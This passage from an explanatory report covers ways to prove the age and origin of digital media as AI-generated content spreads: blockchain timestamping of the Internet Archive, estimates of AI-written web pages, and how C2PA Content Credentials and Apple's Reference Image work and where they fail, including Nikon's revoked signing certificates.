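Deliberate timestamping could have fixed the dates of far more material. The biggest attempt came in the spring of 2017, when Peter Todd, the programmer who leads OpenTimestamps, stamped nearly all the files in the Internet Archive's collections. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*, he combined the hashes of 750 million files in a Merkle tree, which joins hashes in pairs until one is left, and put that last hash into a single Bitcoin transaction. A tree with 30 levels can hold just over a billion files, so the proof for any one file needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. Three colleagues built a website where anyone could search the collection and check a file in a browser.

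Spring 2017 is earlier than every date in the table above, so none of the tools listed there could have made a film, recording or book that the stamp covers.

Some of the coverage promised more than this. Digital Journal's *Internet Archive ‘carbon dated’ using Bitcoin technology* told readers that the database would show when an item was first published online, which no timestamp can do. Todd was more careful, and said that if he had known in 2008 that Bitcoin was coming, he could have made fake Satoshi papers with genuine timestamps.

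The stamp also left out the Wayback Machine's copies of web pages, which OpenTimestamps hoped to add later. Such copies mattered in Todd's own example. Years before the London trial, Craig Wright had offered a message signed with an encryption key as proof that he was Satoshi. The key was backdated, and a Wayback Machine capture from the period helped to expose it by showing that a different key had been in use.

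Web pages are harder to timestamp than books or films. *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) describes a private archive, "Michael's Evil Wayback", that saved a NASA page on carbon dioxide levels in July 2017 but was showing different content by October. A timestamp on the July copy would have exposed the change. But web archives usually rewrite a page's links and add a banner when they display it, so the hash of what a visitor downloads does not match the hash of what the archive saved. In practice, the archive has to timestamp its own stored files or give outsiders the unaltered files.

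That needed the Internet Archive's help, which did not come. In 2024 a Mastodon user, verpcr, asked about progress and noted that the page with the 2017 timestamps had been down for more than five years. Todd, posting as pete, replied that there had been no progress. As he understood it, some people at the Archive refused to have anything to do with Bitcoin, and probably with him. verpcr found this strange, since the Archive accepts donations in bitcoin.

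Anyone who had not saved a proof before the page went down could no longer prove their files' date, like the OriginStamp users who kept no list. If somebody kept the 750 million hashes in the order Todd used, anyone could rebuild the tree from them. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would take up about 24 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Finding that list and copying it widely would do more for pre-AI material than stamping the same files again, because a new stamp can't recover the 2017 date.

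Other people have looked for large existing collections to timestamp. *timestamping through the Singularity* picks the files of two pirate libraries, Sci-Hub and Library Genesis, which contain about 90 million scientific articles and 7 million books. These circulate as large zip files, and if a stamp covers only a whole zip file, proving the date of one article requires keeping all the others packed with it. Law-abiding libraries are also unlikely to hold the collections, though a publisher could use such a stamp to show that an article is older than a critic alleges.

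### What is left for a file stamped late

Every cut-off in the table has passed, so it is too late in any medium to follow Starling Lab's advice to register historic records before generative AI arrived. If a museum scans an 1890 photograph and timestamps the scan in December 2026, the timestamp can't rule out that an image generator made the picture, and the museum would need other evidence of its age.

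The museum can also sign its catalogue before timestamping it, as *Time stamping an urgent neglected AI safety measure* suggests. This helps if somebody later steals the museum's signing key or takes over the institution. A forger who broke in during 2030 could add an item to the catalogue, but not to the version stamped in 2026.

For the 1890 photograph, the best evidence is the print or glass negative. An examiner can test the paper, the emulsion and how they have aged, so a forger would need period materials as well as a picture. This is a good reason for archives to keep originals after scanning them. Physical testing does not help with material that began as a digital file, since a perfect copy made yesterday shows no physical signs of the original's age.

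Dating such files depends on custody and on copies that other people hold. In the hypothetical strike example, the photograph is from 2014, but its agency first had it timestamped in December 2024. If a newspaper printed it in May 2014, a library's copy of the paper shows that it existed by then, without any cryptography. Newsprint is coarse, so the printed version would confirm the crowd and the larger banners but not a small face at the back. If the newspaper's picture desk still has the file the agency delivered, the agency can compare it exactly with its own.

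Copies count as separate evidence only if they were already held separately before the cut-off. Ten websites that all took the photograph from the agency in 2024 are no better evidence than the agency's own file. Without an outside copy, the agency could still show its job book, its invoice for the day and the photographer's travel receipts. It could have forged any of these, but not a bank's own record of the client's payment.

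### Setting old text aside

Some people treat text from before ChatGPT as a scarce material and compare it to low-background steel, which has very little radioactivity. Fallout from nuclear weapons contaminated much of the steel made after the Second World War, so builders of sensitive radiation detectors have sometimes salvaged older steel. Pant, a former technology chief at The New York Times, gives the example of the battleship USS Indiana, whose hull became part of a shielded room in Washington state. The artist and programmer Kyle McDonald made the comparison on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming of the network company Cloudflare set up a website listing sources of older content.

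The data in wordfreq, which linguists and programmers rely on for estimates of how often people use words in more than 40 languages, stop at 2021. Its creator, Robyn Speer, announced that she would no longer update it because generative AI had "polluted the data", as Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’* reported. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer doubts that anyone has reliable information about how humans have used language since 2021, and cites ChatGPT's overuse of "delve" as one thing that distorts the counts.

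AI developers have a different reason to want old text, since a model trained on the output of earlier models can get worse. In experiments Pant describes, Shumailov and colleagues found that models degraded over successive rounds of such training, even when a tenth of the original data stayed in the mix. Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided the decline by keeping all the original data and adding the generated text to it. These results support keeping old collections, but not training on them alone.

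The comparison with steel fails where it matters most for evidence. A physicist can measure whether steel is radioactive, whatever its history, and manufacturers can make new low-background steel, but nobody can tell for certain who wrote a paragraph by examining it. A collection of pre-AI text is therefore only as good as the evidence for its dates. Anyone who holds one should publish its hash now, which would at least stop people from adding newer text unnoticed later.

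### How much of the new web is AI-written

If AI text were rare, an undated page would probably be human-written, and there would be little need to prove its age. A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Measured shares are much lower but vary widely because researchers count different pages and define "AI-written" differently.

The marketing firm Graphite ran a detector called Surfer on 65,000 pages from Common Crawl and found that AI-generated articles had briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a second Graphite count, of 55,400 English-language pages dated up to March 2026. The share of mainly AI-written articles rose to 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed near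 half since early 2025. Graphite counted only articles and lists, the pages companies are most likely to produce in bulk.

The search-software company Ahrefs got a higher figure by counting pages with any trace of AI. It found AI text in 74.2% of 900,000 pages created in April 2025 (cited in Gandon 2026, a message to a web standards mailing list). Only 2.5% of the pages were purely AI-written, and another 71.7% mixed AI and human writing.

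Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimate that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They drew monthly samples from the Wayback Machine, took each page's first capture and ran Pangram v3, a commercial detector, on its longest paragraph. In their tests, the detector made no mistakes on passages of more than 50 words, but it is likely to do worse on the whole web, where pages are full of menus and standard phrases.

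The two studies of all pages, old and new, disagree more than one would expect, given that both used Common Crawl and the same free detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, and on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues estimated 24% for pages in all languages in August 2026, and 32.8% for English pages alone.

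Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies handled the detector's errors. At Pew's setting, Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably false alarms. Pew checked 62,370 pages against the company's paid detector and found that the two agreed on 96% of them, but it did not adjust its figures for AI text that both had missed. Visokay and colleagues seem to have used a more sensitive setting, which wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They corrected for these false alarms, using a separate rate for each kind of page. They also corrected for misses, which were common. In tests, the detector caught only about 72% of fully AI-generated English text and 36% of such text in other languages. Pew's figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high,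 but neither study shows how much of the difference this explains.

The share also depends on who runs the site. Visokay and colleagues estimate it at 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov ones. A page from a US government site is therefore less likely to be AI-made than one from an unknown company, though this doesn't prove that any particular page is human-made.

Visokay and colleagues could correct for false alarms only because Common Crawl had saved billions of pages from 2019 to 2021, when almost any page flagged as AI-written had to be a mistake. An individual writer has no such archive for comparison. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers have not announced a finding. A dated draft from before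 2019 would clear the author, but a date can't show that a story written since ChatGPT's release was written without AI.

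## How do Content Credentials record origin and time?

A date can't show that a photograph taken in 2026 is free of AI, because convincing image generators already existed by then. Evidence about a new record has to come from how it was made, and Content Credentials are meant to capture that evidence at the time. A camera that supports the C2PA standard signs a statement about each picture as it saves the file, and editing programs add more signed statements. The standard also covers video, sound and PDFs.

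C2PA (2026) set out the rules in version 2.3 of its technical specification, dated 5 January. imgkey's unofficial *specifications index* lists version 2.4 as current, so some details may have changed.

In an invented example, a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street in March 2026. A newspaper's picture editor crops and brightens it, and a reader checks the published version in 2031.

### In the camera

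The camera builds the credential in four steps:

1. It writes a set of assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. These may include the camera's make, the time and place, a thumbnail of the picture and an entry recording that the camera created the file.
2. It hashes the picture and stores the hash as another assertion. C2PA calls this a hard binding, because it fits this file and no other, not even a resized copy.
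3. It lists all the assertions, each with its own hash, in a short document called the claim, which also names the camera or its software.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key and embeds the assertions, the claim and the signature in the picture file.

The signature covers only the claim, but it indirectly protects the assertions and the picture too. If a forger changed a pixel, the picture would no longer match its hash. If the forger then replaced that hash, the assertion would no longer match the claim, and changing the claim to match would invalidate the signature.

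The credential sits inside the file whose hash it contains, so the camera leaves the credential's own part of the file out of the hash calculation. Otherwise, adding the credential would change the hash. A program may also leave out other parts, such as the ordinary metadata, and checking programs have to report when this happens.

C2PA recommends including the metadata in the hash, but hashing metadata does not mean the signer vouches for them. If the ordinary metadata give the wrong location, the signer is responsible only if it repeated that location in its own assertion. The claim also lists the signer's own assertions separately from those the signer passes on, such as a caption the photographer typed. A reader of the flood picture can therefore attribute the statement "this camera took the picture" to the signer, but not the town name in the caption.

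### In the editing program

When the picture editor opens the photograph, the editing program checks the camera's credential and records the result. It treats the original as an "ingredient" of the new file that will be published, copies the camera's credential into that file and adds a second one. The second credential contains a list of the edits, a hash of the cropped picture and the program's signature.

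The editor has changed the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches the published file, and a checking program compares the picture only with the hash in the newest credential. The program can still confirm that the camera's signature is valid and that nobody has altered the camera's statements. But it can't check whether the editor opened the picture that the camera signed, so it has to rely on what the editing program recorded. C2PA's *FAQs* acknowledge that a full check of an ingredient requires the ingredient itself.

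If the newspaper keeps the original file, anyone with access to it can repeat the check. Otherwise, the reader may still have the camera's signed thumbnail to compare with the published picture. A removed person would probably be noticeable at that size, but a changed number plate would not.

The newspaper may also want to hide the exact location, perhaps to protect a resident who let the photographer in. It can delete the location assertion from the camera's credential if the new claim records the deletion. The rules forbid deleting the list of edits or the hash of the picture. C2PA also recommends that programs declare whether their list of edits is complete.

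### In the reader's program

In 2031 the reader opens the published picture in a validator, a program that checks credentials. It does the following, though not necessarily in this order:

1. It finds the credential in the file or, failing that, in a separate file or at a web address.
2. It checks any trusted timestamp on the signature.
3. It traces the signer's certificate back to an issuer on its trust list, and looks for evidence that the issuer has revoked the certificate.
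4. It checks the signature on the claim.
5. It checks each assertion against its hash in the claim, and examines the credentials of any ingredients.
6. It hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the newest credential.

C2PA defines three grades for credentials. A well-formed credential follows the format's rules. A valid credential is also unchanged since signing and has a sound signature, made while the signer's certificate was in force. A trusted credential meets those conditions and comes from a signer whose certificate leads back to the trust list.

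The last grade matters most against forgers because anyone can create a certificate in a camera maker's name and sign a picture with it. The signature will be mathematically correct, but checking the certificate against the trust list exposes the false name.

### What a trusted credential establishes

If the validator reports that the flood picture's newest credential is trusted and the hash matches, the reader knows that a product with a certificate from a listed issuer signed the credential's statements, and that nobody has since changed them or the parts of the file that the hash covers. These checks don't establish whether the statements are true. C2PA's trust model deals only with the signer's identity, and C2PA's principles say that the specification should make no "value judgments" about the quality of provenance data.

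The signer is usually a product rather than a person. Version 2.0 of the standard, from January 2024, removed the fields that identified people. According to the *FAQs*, the core standard leaves out authors to protect privacy, though some groups are developing extensions that name them. The flood picture's credential can therefore show what kind of camera was used, but not who took the picture.

A credential doesn't show that the scene was genuine, since a camera will sign a photograph of a film set. A missing credential isn't evidence of forgery, because most cameras in use don't write one.

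### Finding a lost credential

Some websites strip out the credential when they process a picture. The standard provides two ways for a program to find it again in a repository, provided that somebody put a copy there. A watermark is an invisible pattern in the pixels that can carry a reference to the stored credential. A fingerprint is a code computed from what the picture looks like, so a resized version has the same code or nearly the same one. ARCHANGEL's video codes worked on a similar principle.

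C2PA doesn't allow a watermark or fingerprint to replace the hash. The website has probably recompressed the flood picture, so the hash in the recovered credential won't match it. According to C2PA, a program can't tell from the mismatch whether somebody altered the picture or the search found the wrong credential, so it has to reject the credential either way. The reader can still use the recovered credential to find the newspaper's version and compare the two pictures by eye.

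### The camera's clock and the authority's clock

A credential can contain several times, set by different parties:

| Time | Who sets it | What it proves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capture time in the metadata | The camera's clock | Only what that clock showed |
| Claimed time of signing | The signing program | Only what the program recorded |
| Trusted timestamp | A time-stamping authority | The signature existed by then |

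The trusted timestamp is an ordinary RFC 3161 token. After signing, the camera or program sends the timestamp authority a hash computed from the signature and stores the token the authority returns. The signature depends on the claim, and the claim depends on the picture's hash, so the token dates all three.

C2PA encourages timestamps but doesn't require them, because cameras often have no connection in the field. A camera can sign offline, and another program can add a timestamp later. If the photographer took the flood picture on a Tuesday and the newspaper obtained the timestamp on Thursday, the not-later-than date is Thursday, and the only evidence for Tuesday is the camera's clock.

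A validator may compare the claimed signing time with the time in the timestamp token. It should report a problem if the claimed time is later than the token's time or outside the certificate's validity period. A claimed time from a clock running a month slow would usually pass both checks.

The token also lets a validator accept signatures after their certificates expire. Suppose the certificates for the camera and the editing program both expired at the end of 2027. Without a token, a validator in 2031 can't determine whether the signatures were made in 2026 or by somebody using an old key after its certificate expired, so C2PA requires it to reject them. With a token from March 2026, the validator checks that the certificates were valid at that time and accepts the signatures.

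A signature with a token from 2026 would also stand if the issuer revoked the camera's certificate in 2028.

The authority's own certificate will expire too, but C2PA still accepts a token dated within that certificate's validity period. However, the standard doesn't require validators to check whether the certificate has been revoked, so they might keep accepting the authority's tokens after its key is known to have been stolen.

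C2PA states that validators can check a timestamped signature indefinitely, and its *FAQs* call forging a credential infeasible unless someone breaks current cryptographic standards. The December warnings about RSA and elliptic curves make this less reassuring, because version 2.3 accepts only certificates based on those two methods. Anyone who wants a credential from 2026 to count as evidence in 2050 should add a hash-linked timestamp.

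### Who gets on the trust list

The trust list contains certificate issuers, not cameras. C2PA keeps a second list for the issuers that certify time-stamping authorities. The certificates are the same general type as those that secure websites. C2PA (2025) explained that it preferred established technology to new inventions.

A product must pass C2PA's conformance programme to get a certificate from a listed issuer. The programme checks that products follow the specification and meet its security requirements. It also covers validators and the issuers themselves, and C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass. Before granting a certificate, the issuer may ask for evidence from the product's hardware, for instance that a secure chip holds the key.

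Each certificate contains an assurance level, which reflects how much scrutiny the product passed. A higher level should make it harder to steal the key or trick the product into signing something false, but it does not make a caption more likely to be accurate.

A validator can also accept signers that are not on C2PA's list, because its user may add other lists or keep a private list of known signers, as a newsroom might for its regular freelancers. The same picture can therefore be trusted in one program but not in another. Version 2.3 lets a program record which list it used.

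Before the programme existed, C2PA's Verify website relied on an interim list. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026 and no longer adds or updates certificates on it. Certificates already on the list work until they expire, and anything signed while they were in force remains valid under the older rules. Validators may still use the frozen list, but they must show which signatures depend on it.

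The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, says on its *Trust lists* help page that Verify still uses the interim list and that it plans to move Verify to the new lists later. Until then, Verify may not recognise a signer that appears only on the new lists. A reader who gets an "unknown signer" message should try another validator before suspecting the picture.

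Someone who checks the flood picture in 2050 will need to know which issuers C2PA accepted in 2026. An archive can save copies of both lists with its files, so the check doesn't depend on C2PA still publishing them.

### Cameras and phones in late 2026

Leica released the first camera with built-in Content Credentials, the M11-P, in 2023. By August 2024, a C2PA (2024) slide presentation listed Leica, Sony and Nikon among the companies with working code. Canon followed with a system for newsrooms in May 2026.

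Google brought the standard to a larger market in 2025 with the Pixel 10, whose camera app adds a credential to every JPEG photograph. Google said the app had reached assurance level 2, the highest that C2PA then defined. Google also built a time-stamping authority with a protected clock into the phone, so it can date pictures without a network connection. This removes the delay between capture and stamping, but the timestamp then comes from a chip in the photographer's own phone rather than from an independent service.

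Sony offers verification of still pictures but not video, according to *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its page for photographers dated December 2026. Sony, which co-chairs C2PA, also uses depth information to check that the camera recorded a three-dimensional subject and not a picture on a screen. This month it opened the service to individual photographers, who need a licence and a compatible camera (Stout, *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*). They can share the results as web reports (Pageau, 2026, *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*). These reports are easy for a picture editor to read, but an editor who reads only the report is trusting Sony's website and has not checked the file.

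### Apple's alternative

Apple (2026) announced its own system, Reference Image, on 9 September. It is an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) described how it works in a technical account six days later:

1. The image sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system handles them.
2. The phone adds two trusted timestamps, one obtained before the picture and one after. The result is a "digital negative".
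3. If the user wants a reference image, the phone uploads the negative to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. These servers turn the raw data into a viewable picture, and Apple says that not even its own staff can see the data.
4. Apple's signing service signs the finished reference image.

The user can then edit the ordinary photograph, and a viewer can compare it with the reference image to see what changed.

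The earlier timestamp shows that the picture was taken no earlier than a certain time, which C2PA's timestamp can't do. The phone requests a new token about every 15 minutes and keeps the latest. Nobody could have known that token in advance, so it works like the newspaper in the hostage photograph. With a good connection, the two tokens should narrow the time of the picture to a window of about 15 minutes. If the phone has been out of range for two days, the window will be at least two days.

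Apple criticises systems based on C2PA because somebody could compromise any program in the editing chain without the viewer noticing. This is a fair objection to how C2PA handles ingredients, since the reader of the flood picture relies on the editing program's report. The objection matters less if the newspaper still has the camera's original, which anyone can check directly. Apple also objects to signing a picture only after the phone's software has processed it, because compromised software could alter it first.

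Apple's design depends on Apple itself, because the final signature comes from the company and not from a certificate that identifies the photographer. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's explanation that this prevents outsiders from linking two photographs to the same phone. Apple can also revoke a single fraudulent picture, or every picture from one sensor, which is more precise than revoking a certificate that many pictures share. However, everyone has to rely on Apple to do it.

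Reference Image was not available in China at launch, and users in the European Union could view reference images but not take them. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomed the feature but raised unanswered questions. Gregory and colleagues at WITNESS, a human rights group, began building tools for trustworthy capture about 15 years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake, and they approached Apple around 2016. Few people filming in such places are likely to own a phone that starts at $1,199.

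### Scans and older files

Most of what archives hold did not come from a camera that digitally signs its files. In 2025 the Library of Congress began working with other libraries, archives, museums and government bodies on how they might use the Content Credentials standard.

When an archive scans a photograph, its software can record whether the source was a print or a negative, and add the catalogue number. Credentials use separate terms for prints, negatives and pictures taken with a digital camera. If the museum in the earlier example signed its scan of the 1890 photograph in December 2026, the credential would show who made the scan and that nobody had altered it since, but not how old the print is.

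An older digital file has no credential from its creation. If an archive opens one and signs a new version, a validator will report that the ingredient's provenance is unknown. The archive can describe the file's history in an assertion, but that description is only the archive's claim, like the photo agency's signed statement about the strike picture.

Embedding a credential can also damage older evidence, because it changes the file's hash. If the agency embedded one in its only copy of the 2014 strike photograph, the 2015 timestamp would no longer match. The standard allows the credential to be a separate file, so the agency can leave the photograph untouched.

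One credential can cover a folder by listing a hash for each file. The county archive could sign the council's 2009 videos as a single collection when they arrive, and a validator would later report any listed file that was missing or altered.

Archives will also start to receive files that already have credentials. If an archive receives the flood picture in 2035 and converts it to a new format, it can sign the converted file and list the newspaper's version as an ingredient. As with any conversion, it should keep the original file, here the newspaper's version, so that later readers can check the newspaper's credential against it.

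## Where do Content Credentials fall short?

The flood picture was easy to check because the camera signed a picture it had taken, the editing program recorded the edits accurately, and the picture reached the reader with its credential attached, all as the C2PA standard intends. But at least one camera has signed pictures it never took, and websites often discard credentials before anyone can check them.

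### The pug in the cockpit

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released a software update that let its Z6III camera add Content Credentials to photographs. The feature was mainly for media organisations and creators whose work needs a high level of trust. Nikon suspended it about a week later, after the photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the camera would also sign pictures it had not taken. *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (Nikon Rumors, 2025) reproduces the company's notice.

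Horshack's first example came from a second Nikon camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that he later got his certified camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug piloting an airliner. The signature was valid because the camera made it with its own key.

Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued for the feature, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. It told owners that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Genuine photographs lost their credentials too, because their signatures could not be distinguished from the one on the pug picture. A trusted timestamp would not have helped, because the flaw had existed since the service opened. Proof that a camera signed a picture on 30 August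 would not show that the camera took it.

The revocation didn't fully work. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until they next connected to Nikon's online service. Public checking tools also kept accepting the pictures, because by default they did not look up whether an issuer had revoked a certificate. When Horshack made a tool do the lookup, his pictures failed the check. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to make the lookup automatic, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

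heise online's *Photo news* thought the actual damage was probably small, because few people used credentials yet. It suggested that the companies behind the standard test one another's camera software before release, even if that delays a product. An outsider found this flaw within days, so a rival's engineers might well have caught it.

### Cameras, phones and screens

Signing keys are hard to protect on cameras and computers. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain that the owner of an ordinary computer can replace or alter any program on it. A signing program there may therefore sign whatever the owner wants. Phones protect keys better because they can isolate the signing program from other apps and the owner, and can report whether anyone has modified it. Even so, in August 2026 a researcher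 reported that Android phone cameras could also produce valid credentials for false pictures.

Young and colleagues conclude that nobody can have high confidence in a credential from a conventional offline camera, and that manufacturers need to build secure hardware into the device. C2PA addresses this by including an assurance level in each certificate, which checking programs can use to see how well the product guards its key. When Young and colleagues wrote, no guidance existed on how to show those levels to readers. If one platform hides pictures with low-level credentials and another displays them normally, the same photograph will look doubtful on the first and trustworthy on the second.

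A forger may not need to defeat the camera's security, since an uncompromised camera will sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen. Sony's depth check is meant to catch such photographs. Gregory noted that Apple's technical account of its rival system does not specify whether the system's fraud checks look for them.

heise online argued that photographing a monitor does not defeat the system, because a credential can also record who took the picture, where and when. A picture of the US president from an unknown person in a village would persuade nobody. This is a fair point about press photographers who choose to identify themselves. It doesn't help with an anonymous witness, and C2PA's core standard no longer has fields for people's names.

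### Between the camera and the reader

Some social media sites remove credentials when people upload pictures, and a screenshot does not preserve them. OpenAI's Sora attaches credentials to the videos it makes. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. The same year, Indicator, a publication about online deception, audited Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of its AI-generated test posts.

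Both tests measured what viewers saw, not whether the credential survived. A platform could fail the tests while keeping the credential in the file, or pass them by reading the credential, adding a label and then deleting it.

Young and colleagues give a newer but smaller example. In February 2026, they made one image with a Microsoft program that attached a credential, and showed how five platforms displayed it. LinkedIn automatically showed the credential's icon, which brought up the details when clicked. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the person posting the image had opted in to one, which a forger would not do.

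The example doesn't show what those four platforms would have done without the uploader's help. *Signals of Provenance* (Ide, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the platforms' policies and found that TikTok automatically labels posts when it detects a Content Credential, and that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does so when it detects certain signals embedded in a file. The low scores in the 2025 tests suggest that automatic labelling often fails in practice, though platforms may have improved since.

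All three tests used AI-generated material, so they don't measure how often a genuine photograph keeps its credential. An "AI info" label also doesn't help a newspaper show readers that a camera took its flood picture.

California has passed a law on both problems. According to Young and colleagues, from January 2027 large platforms must look for provenance data in the files people post, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. Some companies are acting before the law takes effect. In *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, Sood (2026) reported in September that Google's messaging app can now show credentials for photographs, video and audio on Android phones.

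### When there is no credential

Most genuine pictures have no credentials. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* reported that the Content Authenticity Initiative had more than 6,000 members by early 2026, but membership reflects interest in the standard, not how many pictures carry credentials. Young and colleagues expect checks on most files to find no credentials until more products sign their output.

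How much an absent credential proves depends on how common credentials are among genuine pictures. Suppose an editor has 100 genuine photographs and 100 forgeries, and none of the forgeries has a credential:

- If 1 of the genuine photographs has a credential, the pictures without one are 99 genuine and 100 forged. The editor has learned almost nothing.
- If 90 of the genuine photographs have credentials, the pictures without one are 10 genuine and 100 forged. A missing credential is now a strong reason for suspicion.

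How much a missing credential matters depends on what share of genuine pictures of the same kind and age carry one. Credentials may become normal at news agencies while remaining rare among people filming a massacre on cheap phones, and an editor who applied the agencies' share to that footage would reject real evidence. The first camera with credentials went on sale in 2023. Practically no photographs from before then have credentials, and that will not change, so the 2014 strike photograph should lose no credibility for lacking one.

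Young and colleagues expect the public to make this mistake anyway. As people get used to seeing credentials, they may start to doubt everything without them, including a witness's recording of human rights abuses. If companies label only AI-generated pictures, people may make the opposite mistake and assume that every unlabelled picture is real. Google gives this "implied truth effect" as a reason to record how all media were made (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*).

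An editor with no credential to check may turn to detection software, but when forgeries are rare, many of the pictures it flags are genuine. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, gives the arithmetic for a detector that catches 90% of synthetic pictures and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If 1% of pictures are synthetic, then in a set of 10,000 the detector flags 90 of the 100 synthetic pictures and 99 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 48% of the flagged pictures are synthetic. A flag is more likely to be correct for a single disputed photograph that an expert already has other reasons to doubt.

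### How people read the labels

A credential helps only readers who notice it and understand what it covers. Ide and colleagues interviewed 28 people, 15 sighted and 13 blind or with low vision, and watched them go through selected images, videos and audio on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Both groups often overlooked the platforms' AI labels. They relied more on titles, descriptions and comments, and on cues such as a monotone voice or a picture that looked too polished.

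The study interviewed 28 people, so it can't show how often the wider public misses a label, and it covered labels for AI content, not the details of a credential. But the participants' preference for titles and comments is worrying, because anyone can write those. A forger who leaves the word "AI" out of the title removes the sign these participants were most likely to notice. Screen readers, which read a page aloud to blind users, often could not reach the platforms' labels.

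Google Messages has a similar weakness. According to Sood, users have to press and hold a picture, tap "Info" and look for a section on how it was made. People will probably do this for a picture they already doubt, but not for a convincing forgery.

Readers who do see provenance information may still misread it. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues ran an online experiment with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Seeing where a picture came from often made participants doubt deceptive media, as C2PA's supporters hope, especially when it revealed that the picture combined several others. But when the provenance information was incomplete or invalid, some participants disbelieved honest media because they confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture.

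Genuine pictures often end up with invalid credentials. If a program resizes the newspaper's flood picture and leaves the old credential in place, a validator will reject the credential, and some readers would conclude that the flood never happened.

Better wording might help. Poynter, an American journalism institute, compares a credential to a nutrition label, which lists what is in a product without judging it. Young and colleagues want C2PA to set a common design based on research with users, because each platform now uses its own. They also want checking sites to show which part of a picture somebody edited.

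### Sixty combinations

Young and colleagues also asked how far a checker should rely on credentials combined with watermarks and fingerprints, which can recover a lost credential. They listed the results that each method could return after various attacks and errors, and judged what each combination of results would justify, but did not run pictures through real systems. They assumed that a company such as Microsoft had generated and signed the picture on its own well-guarded servers and kept databases of every credential, watermark and fingerprint.

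They counted a result as high confidence only if it established that the file was exactly the one the signer had signed, with the signer's statements unchanged. Of 60 combinations, 20 qualified:

| Credential attached to the file | Combinations | High confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present, and its hash matches the file | 16 | 16 |
| Present, but its hash does not match | 22 | 2 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 |

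A matching credential from a trusted signer settled the question, whatever the other methods found. In the four remaining cases, a watermark led to a stored credential whose hash matched the file. This can reveal that a forger has swapped the attached credential, because the watermark still points to the original.

The watermark route needs an exact match, so it works if somebody has deleted the credential but left the rest of the file alone. A picture that a website has also recompressed falls into the low-confidence group. The combination therefore protects much less well against the changes that pictures ordinarily undergo online.

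Fingerprints never produced a high-confidence result on their own, because two different pictures can share one. Young and colleagues reserve fingerprints for investigators who can compare the pictures by eye. In some of their combinations, a fingerprint leads to a stored credential whose hash matches the file exactly, and they still call this only a possible match. This is too strict, because an exact match is equally good evidence however the program found the credential.

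The pug picture would fit the table's top row, because it had a matching credential from a certificate that checking tools accepted. The analysis excludes it only by assuming that signing happens on secure servers, which leaves out nearly every camera. The results are therefore more useful for proving that a particular company's AI made a picture than for proving that a camera took one.

Watermarks also differ greatly in how well they survive alteration. Jia and colleagues compiled results for nine methods in a shared test, with each detector set to falsely flag one unmarked picture in a thousand. After an AI model regenerated the marked pictures, detection rates ranged from 11.3% to 99.8%. After another model turned them into video, no method's rate exceeded 39.6%. Young and colleagues expect that government hackers could defeat credentials, watermarks and fingerprints alike.

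### Signals that point the wrong way

A signal can also be technically correct and still mislead. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" when it makes real material look synthetic or synthetic material look real. Suppose somebody uses an AI tool to change a few unimportant pixels in the flood picture, and the tool correctly records that AI modified it. If a platform reduces that record to an "AI" label, the real flood looks invented, and officials who want people to ignore it could point to the label. Showing the original thumbnail and the edited area would let readers see how little had changed.

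Young and colleagues describe a forger who signs an AI-made picture with a stolen certificate. The defence depends on somebody reporting the theft and on every checking program updating its list of trusted signers. After the Nikon revocation, not every program updated its list.

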